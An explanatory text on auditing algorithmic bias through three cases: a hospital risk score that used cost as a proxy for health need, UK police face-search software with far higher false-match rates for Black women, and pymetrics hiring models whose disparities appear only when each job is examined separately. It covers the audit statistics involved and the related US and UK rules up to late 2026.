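Another difficulty is that a prediction of next year's health can be checked only after that year ends, and the hospital keeps using the score in the meantime. In this case, the patient data ended in 2015 and the paper appeared in October 2019. A hospital that examined its own records every year would be much quicker, but it would still use each new version for a year before it had a full set of outcomes.

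Even complete, up-to-date health records would not show how much each patient would gain from joining the programme, which is what matters most for it. Nobody can observe this gain, because that would require seeing the same patient's health both with and without the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and the study makes the same assumption. But someone with six stable conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with two uncontrolled ones. The number of chronic conditions is therefore also a proxy for benefit, although a closer one than cost.

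The programme can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge the score. If a nurse helps a patient lower their blood pressure, the patient's records will understate how much they needed the help. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests and ruled out a large effect of this kind. Such an effect was unlikely because only 1.3% of the patient-years in the sample involved enrolment. The problem would be serious for a programme that enrolled a third of all patients.

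Hospitals have an advantage over many other organisations because they hold health records for the patients the score passed over, whereas a welfare office may learn the truth only about the people it investigated.

### How to choose a second measure

A check for bias starts with finding a measure that is closer to the system's purpose than its target is. Care management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that cared only about money would have had reason to check the score against avoidable costs rather than total costs.

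It also helps if the second measure has different sources of error from the first. Total cost and the number of specialist appointments both fall when a patient can't get to a clinic, so checking one against the other would reveal little. Blood pressure is a better check because missing an appointment doesn't lower it. The 2019 study is convincing largely because it used several measures of this sort. Diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results each have gaps, but it's unlikely that the gaps all made Black patients look sicker than they were.

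When the measures disagree, the practitioner has to find out how each one was recorded. If group B has fewer diagnoses than group A but worse blood test results, missed diagnoses are the likely explanation.

### What to do without one

Organisations that have only the data on which the developer trained the model can still ask what the prediction target stands for. One question in the 2022 checklist is whether the target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". Someone who knows how the records come about can answer this without statistics, by thinking of reasons why the proxy might change while the need stays the same. However, a team that is confident in its proxy can simply tick the box. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed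 health models produce biased results.

A team can also repeat the three-model experiment by training one model for each plausible target and comparing whom they select. The choice of target matters little if the models select mostly the same people, but if one group's share doubles from one model to another, the choice is important, and the team may have made it without noticing. The experiment doesn't show which target is right, and the model that selects the most Black patients is not necessarily the fairest.

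This approach may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the question of cost and health using AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn each possible target for each group. The researchers compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets. They report that 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, were enough to find which target led to the least bias. This was about 3% of the data available to them. A hospital could therefore have clinicians review the notes of about a thousand patients and use their judgements as one of the possible targets. However, the researchers had an easier task than most hospitals would, because they chose a case in which the answer was already known.

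A team that cannot replace a flawed target can still examine the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) investigates how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are identified for the same kind of care programme. Adding an input can make a model worse at identifying ill patients, although developers often assume that more inputs make a better model. Suppose a cost model includes the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic. People who live far away use less care, so including distance improves the prediction of cost but lowers their scores, even when they are just as ill as other patients.

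Both papers build on the 2019 finding as an established result. Neither confirms it with new data from other hospitals, so the developer's own rerun on 3.7 million patients is stronger evidence for it.

### Can an audit approve the wrong objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the risk score to criticise the audits that regulators increasingly rely on. They write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Auditors who start after an institution has chosen the model's objective may find consistent performance and equal error rates, and so approve an unequal policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", because a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They do not accuse auditors of hiding anything.

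Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to establish who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and which proxies the system uses and why. They also want auditors to find out who controls the data and the model, who gains from the system, who is harmed by its errors, and whether people can challenge a decision. They would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new regulator.

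The risk score supports much of this. An auditor who accepted cost as the objective would have found a well-calibrated model. But Ragnedda and Ruiu also say that technical audits are necessary, and the same case shows why. The developer could have honestly answered the question about proxies by saying that it predicted cost because sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues call that choice reasonable, and the whole industry was making it openly. It took a technical audit that compared the scores with patients' health instead of their cost to show that the proxy was failing Black patients and by how much.

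Ragnedda and Ruiu also write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share to 46.5%, but that figure comes from the simulation. The model that predicted chronic conditions selected a group that was 26.7% Black, still a large increase from 14.1%.

The argument is strongest when people disagree about the programmes' aim. These programmes were partly meant to save money. If a hospital declares that saving money is the only purpose, the comparison with health still shows how pursuing that purpose harms Black patients, but it no longer shows that the score fails to serve its purpose. Somebody then has to decide whether the hospital may run the programme on those terms, and no error rate can settle that question.

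### The US rules in late 2026

US law still gives hospitals a reason to look for this kind of bias, but a weaker one than in 2024. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler formulas. According to the department's summary, relayed in The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, hospitals and others must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools.

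The duty to identify tools applies to those whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected attribute. It would have covered the commercial score, which used age and sex, but might not cover a similar score without those inputs, however badly it treated Black patients.

Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. Shortly before that date, the American College of Radiology warned its members that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which made its enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. The ruling did not strike down the section on decision support tools, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirms that the rule's other provisions remain in force.

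A change to a different law may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS used to apply it to practices with a discriminatory effect, intended or not. In July 2026 HHS ended this "disparate-impact" liability. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. The risk score's developer had left race out, and Obermeyer and colleagues present the case as an example of inadvertent bias. A finding like theirs would therefore probably not be enough to show a violation of Title VI today.

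LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a briefing from an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. It adds that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from bringing disparate-impact claims under Title VI, leaving enforcement to the government. The rule on decision support tools has not formally changed. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain how HHS would now treat unintended bias in a risk score.

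Hospitals will also have less information about the tools they buy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 developers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, including the tool's intended use, training data, known risks and how it was validated. A hospital that read such a description might have noticed that the developer had trained a score for health needs on costs and tested it only against costs.

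In October 2026 the federal office that certifies this software, ONC, finalised a rule that drops the requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the change as the end of AI "model cards". The rule takes effect in late December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

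Hospitals can compare risk scores with health using only the scores and their own patients' records. If the two don't match, hospitals will have to ask the vendor what the score predicts to find out why.

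## UK police face searches: comparing error rates by ethnicity and sex

Police forces often can't tell whether a face search gave the right answer. When the software finds nobody, the suspect may not be in the database, or the software may have missed their photograph. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, avoided this problem when it tested the software that searches the Police National Database, because it photographed volunteers and controlled whose pictures went into the test database. It found that wrong matches were far more common in searches for Black women than in searches for white people or Black men. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, had early results in March 2024, but in November 2026 the police were still waiting for replacement software.

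### How a search works

Police run a retrospective face search after a crime, when they have a picture of somebody they can't identify. This "probe image" may come from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The operator compares it with photographs of people the police have held in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, the Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month.

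The software turns the face in the probe image into a numerical template. It then compares this template with others in the database and calculates similarity scores, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software returns a ranked list of candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

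If the person in the probe image is in the database, the software can fail to return them. If the person isn't there, every candidate it returns is wrong. The laboratory measures the second kind of error with the false positive identification rate:

false positive identification rate = searches for absent people that return at least one candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for absent people

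This false positive rate is measured per search rather than per person, so a search counts once whether it returns one wrong candidate or 50. The group labels describe the person in the probe image, but the person at risk is the stranger whom the software returns. The two usually belong to the same ethnic group and sex, so a high rate for Black women mostly puts other Black women at risk.

### The laboratory's test

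The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the program that police use. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 from an earlier study for London's Metropolitan Police. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the youngest came from the police cadets. Of the 401, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black, 168 as white and 24 as being of mixed or other ethnicity.

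There were 3,914 photographs of the volunteers. Some imitated custody photographs, with even lighting and a plain background. Others were selfies, ordinary digital photographs, or smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street.

The laboratory built a database from about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white). It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer and searched for the volunteers using 3,513 of their other pictures. It then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out of the database, so any candidate the system returned was wrong.

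With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and the three exceptions were too few to reveal any difference between groups. But without a threshold it returns somebody in every search, even when the person sought isn't in the database, so the laboratory also had to measure how it behaved at different thresholds.

### Wrong returns per 1,000 searches

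At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The table shows these and the remaining rates as wrong returns per 1,000 searches for people not in the database.

| Person in the probe image | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
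| White | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 30 | 53 | 40 |
| Black | 99 | 4 | 55 |
| All volunteers | 38 | 15 | 27 |

The figure of 55 for Black volunteers is an average of a very high rate for 60 women and a low one for 51 men. The software returned a wrong candidate for Black men only a tenth as often as for Asian volunteers, so an auditor who compared only ethnic groups would wrongly conclude that it had a problem with Black people in general. If the laboratory had recruited 20 Black women and 91 Black men, the figure would have been about 21 for the same software.

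Comparing only women and men would also have been misleading. Women's overall rate was two and a half times men's, but excluding Black women it was about 12 per 1,000, slightly below the men's 15. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, although that difference could be due to chance. An auditor who looked only at sex would have reported a problem for white women that hardly existed, and might have missed the higher rate among Asian men.

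The laboratory also found a large difference by age, with 52 wrong returns per 1,000 searches for volunteers in their twenties and 1 for those aged 42 or over. It reports age separately from ethnicity and sex, so the rate for young Black women may have been higher than 99 per 1,000, but dividing 60 women into four age bands would leave about 15 in each.

The rate of 9.9% is also imprecise because it comes from only sixty women. The laboratory's standard error implies a plausible range of about 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for white women. The ratio between the two groups is much less certain. The white volunteers account for about 1,600 searches, so 0.04% corresponds to roughly one wrong return, and a second wrong return would have halved the ratio. Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition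 technology*, gives the difference as "almost 100 times". The arithmetic is correct, but the gap of about 98 wrong returns per 1,000 searches is a more stable figure.

### Earlier tests of face recognition

Well before this study, *Gender Shades* (2018) showed the value of grouping people by more than one attribute at once. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by both skin type and sex. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

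Guessing somebody's sex is a different task from finding them in a database, so the results couldn't show how often a police search would return the wrong person. The US standards agency NIST examined identification in 2019, using 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, but the differences were very small for a few algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* notes that NIST confirmed gaps for women and people with darker skin in some algorithms, while urging caution about conclusions from the earlier research.

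The industry therefore knew about the problem when Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had reached version 5.9 when the laboratory's results came out, but the police database still used 5.5. The problem was also avoidable, since *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), which covers the earlier study for the Metropolitan Police, reports that NEC's algorithm showed no variation between groups in retrospective searches.

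### What the threshold changes

The laboratory reported its results at five thresholds. The second column of the table covers searches for people who are in the database, and the others cover searches for people who are not. All figures are per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong returns, all volunteers | Wrong returns, white women | Wrong returns, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
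| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 149 | 716 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 32 | 385 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes more than 90% of the wrong returns and loses only 8 correct ones in 1,000. Raising it to 0.90 removes the remaining wrong returns but loses another 71 correct ones in 1,000. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

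The choice between a ratio and a difference matters here too. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference between the rates for Black and white women from 567 wrong returns per 1,000 to 98, so far fewer Black women face a false match. But the rate for Black women goes from about five times the rate for white women to about a hundred times, so the bias would seem much worse to someone who tracked only the ratio. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a finding that the system that performed best as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A police force can't work out from that ratio alone how many people in either group it should expect to see wrongly matched.

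At a threshold of 0.90, when the right person is in the database, the software fails to find them in 21 of every 1,000 searches for Asian volunteers, 87 for white volunteers and 131 for Black volunteers. For Black men the figure is 170. A missed match doesn't harm an innocent person, but it may leave a crime unsolved. A force that chose 0.90 to remove false positives could therefore report equal treatment on false positives but unequal treatment on missed matches. At 0.85, the software misses almost the same share of Black and white volunteers.

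### Differences between the test and real searches

Police cannot apply these rates directly to their own searches. The real database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, and every extra photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. Its make-up also differs. If the 19 million photographs have the same demographic mix as recent arrests, they include over 400 times as many pictures of white men as the test database, but only about six times as many of Black women. Wrong returns would then be more common for everybody at a given threshold, and the relative gap between those two groups might be smaller than in the test.

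The overall error rate also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the people in the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. The share of searches that wrongly returned somebody fell from 34% to 13%, because most people arrested are white men, for whom the software makes fewer errors. White men then made up 29% of the top wrong candidates, Asian men 27%, Black men 16% and Black women 9%, although Asian men accounted for about 7% of the arrests and Black women for about 1%. Black women face the highest error rate, but the software would wrongly return more Asian men.

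Most of the test photographs were also sharper than CCTV. The volunteers' faces had to be fully visible and in focus, and the photographer retook blurred smartphone pictures. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, so police may need to adjust the threshold. Pictures in the database also vary in quality. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate judged a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition. The test can't show whether poor pictures widen or narrow the gap between groups.

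The group labels are broad. "Asian" combines people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, and "Black" combines African and Caribbean ones. An average for either group could hide differences within it, as the average for Black volunteers hid the difference between women and men. Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, the laboratory recorded ethnicity rather than skin tone, so its results can't show whether the software makes more errors because of dark skin, certain facial features or hairstyles, or a scarcity of some groups in its training data. The low rate for Black men makes skin tone alone an unlikely explanation.

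The laboratory tested only the software, not the officers who check its candidates. Officers may catch most of the errors, but even if they are equally careful with every group, they won't remove the relative gap. If they reject 95% of wrong returns from every group, the rate falls from 99 to about 5 per 1,000 for Black women and from 1 to 0.05 per 1,000 for white women. The check may also be hard, because the software shows officers the faces that look most like the suspect's.

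### A higher threshold for one month

The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. *Police* (Sarah Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the later dates. The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, and its ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. The final report arrived in April 2025. The laboratory updated it in October for publication, and the Home Office published it on 4 December 2025.

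Wilding and Boffey obtained police documents that show what happened in between. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

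According to the documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but causes a significant loss of operational effectiveness. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The percentages alone can't establish whether the police lost anything useful, because they don't separate right matches from wrong ones. If police pictures behaved like the laboratory's and the higher threshold was no more than 0.90, it would have kept at least 92% of the right matches. Since only 14 searches in 100 still returned anybody, no more than about 15 in 100 could have returned the right person before the change. Another 41 or so in 100 would have returned only wrong people, and the forces would have been complaining mainly about the loss of false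 leads.

But if many police pictures were blurred or badly lit, correct matches would also have had low scores, and the higher threshold could have discarded a lot of them. The forces could have settled this by counting how many of the searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold had led to a confirmed identification. A count of potential matches goes up whenever the software returns a candidate, even if it is the wrong person.

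Wilding and Boffey report that neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would disclose the current threshold. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the figure reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, the software wrongly returned somebody in at least 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women. The summary says the same results show that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

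### Who knew, and who was responsible

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office received the final report the same month that the police inspectorate for England and Wales was pressing forces to search more. The inspectorate recommended that officers check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

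The Home Office supplied the software that police forces used. Jones (2025) says in an earlier written answer, *Police*, that the Home Office, as the provider, commissioned the test so that forces could satisfy themselves that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. The Home Office therefore had the job of finding the bias, while the forces, which also wanted as many leads as possible, had the job of responding to it.

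The Home Office and the police argue that human checks were already protecting the public. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at any match, which is treated only as a lead and never as evidence. After the test, the police reissued training and guidance to remind staff of this. The police documents give their position some support, since they record that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

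That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone the police question after a false match may never learn how their name came up. It is also unknown how many people the police have questioned in this way. Writing on behalf of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, Preston and Lowe (2025) accept in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attribute this more to luck than to planning.

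### The inspection of November 2026

The Home Office responded to the published findings by asking the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a further answer from March, adds that inspectors would look for wrongful arrests. The inspectors reported in November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that inspectors found some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before they acted. Others knew but did not always check enough. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. They repeated that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly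 flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, that human checks make up for biased software, because the inspectors found that some officers did not carry out the checks. However, a small number of bad cases is not enough to establish how often the checks fail, or whether they fail more often for one ethnic group than for another. That comparison would require records of every candidate the officers accepted or rejected.

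There are enough searches for such a study. CaraComp quotes the inspectorate's figures of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Police had recorded a share of 56% before the brief change of threshold in 2024. The two percentages may not cover the same databases, but they give no sign that forces have returned to a stricter setting.

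### The replacement and the new law

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, and the same laboratory has tested it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test says police can use the algorithm at settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The summary doesn't give the error rates, which are in the full report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

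The new algorithm's fair setting offers only limited reassurance, because the old algorithm had one too, at least for wrong returns. At 0.85 the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, and at 0.90 there were no wrong returns. The bias persisted because the police preferred a setting that produced more matches. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still finds enough suspects at its fair setting and the police keep it there. According to the summary, the Home Office will monitor fairness in use, but the police may consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy".

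In December 2025 the Home Office expected to trial the new algorithm early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it was due to enter service that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can begin to introduce it in 2027. It also describes the algorithm as "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the test summary makes.

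The same announcement sets out plans for a law on police use of face recognition. Any such technology would have to undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor the police and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks what the oversight will consist of and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament as of 17 November, the date of the statement.

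The Home Office commissioned an independent test that found the bias, so a duty to test would not have been enough in this case. The outcome might have been different if the Home Office had been required to publish the results promptly, or if the police had needed someone else's permission to lower the threshold again.

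## pymetrics hiring models: comparing selection rates job by job

An employer can't count all of a hiring model's mistakes, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, but it can compare how often the model recommends applicants from each group. pymetrics, whose models assess job applicants by how they play online games, had published such a comparison across all its clients and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison separately for each job. At about one job in ten, the model recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most recommended group.

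### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. One game involves popping balloons. The model's inputs are numerical features of each applicant's play and do not include name, race, sex or age.

pymetrics trains a model for a client on two sets of examples. The positive examples are at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, who play the games themselves. The negative examples are random profiles from the company's database. The model therefore learns to tell the client's staff from people in general, which is different from telling good workers from bad ones. The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to include.

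The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants pass. The employer makes the final decision, but positions averaged 2,404 applications, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as practically a rejection. Some clients saw three or five grades instead of two, but the researchers used the two-way split that pymetrics uses in its own publications.

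The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied them under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information from the paper but not veto the findings. About 40% of applicants had reported their race. The researchers had no names from which to estimate the race of the rest, so they left those applicants out of the racial comparisons.

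### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

In 1978 several US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", a hiring procedure may have an adverse impact on a group whose impact ratio is below 0.8:

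impact ratio = s₁ ÷ s₂ < 0.8

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group in question and s₂ is that of the most selected group. Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant, using a two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the share selected from both groups combined. The test compares the gap in selection rates with the random variation expected in groups of that size. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

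Suppose a model recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 45 of 100 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. The model recommends 75 of the 200 applicants overall, so p is 0.375 and the formula's denominator is 0.068. Ignoring the minus sign, z is 0.15 ÷ 0.068, or about 2.2, and the researchers would flag the position.

With 6 of 20 Black applicants and 9 of 20 white applicants selected, the ratio is still 0.67, but z is only about 1.0. A gap of three people could easily be due to chance, so the position is not flagged. At these selection rates, the gap becomes statistically significant only when each group has about 80 applicants.

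The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on how selective the job is. If a model selects 95% of one group and 77% of another, the ratio is 0.81 and the model passes the test, although it rejects the second group almost five times as often. With rates of 4% and 3%, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails.

### Pooled rates and separate jobs

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. With this many applications, though, the gap between Black and white applicants is far too large to be due to chance.

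The result is different when calculated separately for each position. The last two columns of the table count only positions still flagged after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Group | Positions checked | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
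| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The percentages of applications are higher than the percentages of positions because flagged positions tend to have more applicants. This is partly an effect of the test, which detects the same gap more easily among 2,000 applicants than among 50.

If applicants to the flagged positions had all been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. Dividing these numbers by the applications involved gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants, much larger than the pooled gaps of 5.8 and 5.0 points.

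Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial disparities. A tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and these patterns would cancel out in the average.

Pooling jobs can also hide bias when every job disadvantages the same group. In this invented example, most applicants pass for the warehouse job but not for the finance job.

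| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 0.78 for Black applicants |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 0.75 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.97 for white applicants |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps in selection rates are statistically significant. But when the two jobs are pooled, the figures pass and Black applicants appear to do slightly better, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

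Something similar must have happened in the pymetrics data. Adding the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, above the white rate. So at the other positions, either the models favoured Black applicants or Black applicants more often chose jobs where most people pass. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, favours the first explanation. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bana says they found roughly the pattern of a model over-selecting a group for warehouse work and under-selecting it for finance. But only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so strong bias against them seems to have been rare.

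Grouping positions by type of work also hides most of the problem. The 48 computing and mathematical positions have an overall impact ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, which passes the 0.8 threshold, but eight of them fail individually even after the correction. Architecture and engineering is the only field with an overall ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. It has at most ten positions for each group.

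### Many tests and few applicants

If two groups did not really differ at any of 772 positions, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still find a significant gap, in one direction or the other, at about 39 of them. Also requiring a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, mainly at positions with many applicants, where chance gaps are small.

Bommasani and colleagues accounted for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of (rank ÷ number of tests) × 0.05. The analyst then finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that gap, and every gap with a smaller p-value, as statistically significant.

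Say an employer tests ten jobs and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. All five are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the correction lowers their limits to 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. Only the first three then count as significant, provided the other five p-values are above 0.05. On average, no more than about 5% of the gaps that remain significant after the correction should be false alarms.

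The correction removed 40 of the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants, where the evidence was weakest, but only 54 of the 136 for Black applicants, which is good reason to believe that the remaining 82 are mostly real. It also discards some real gaps. The researchers suggest that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer. If that employer has only one position, there is only one test and no correction is needed.

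The researchers also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. This is meant to keep ratios based on a handful of people from counting as evidence, but the minimum applies to all groups combined, so a position with 28 white applicants and two Black applicants would qualify. If the model recommended 16 of the white applicants and neither of the Black applicants, the impact ratio would be zero, but z would be only about 1.6. The position would count as checked even though the check could hardly have detected a disparity.

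The results for any given group leave out about half of the 1,746 positions, so the 10.62% covers only the 772 positions where the researchers could compare Black applicants with others. The researchers expect that missing data made them underestimate the number of people affected. That is likely for the raw count, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

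Dividing applicants into more groups creates another difficulty. When the researchers split each racial group by sex, the share of applications going to flagged positions rose from 26% for all Black applicants to 44% for Black women and 35% for Black men. A similar split in the police face searches showed that the problem was concentrated among Black women. In the hiring data, the share rose for both sexes, probably in large part because the comparison group changed. With more groups, the highest selection rate tends to be higher, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios.

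### Why the vendor's checks found nothing

Researchers at pymetrics published the pooled analysis in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues obtained similar pooled figures but call pooling an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidelines, which measure adverse impact for each job and are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. A pooled ratio describes the vendor's effect on applicants as a whole, but each applicant applies for a particular job, and an employer that buys one model needs to know what that model does.

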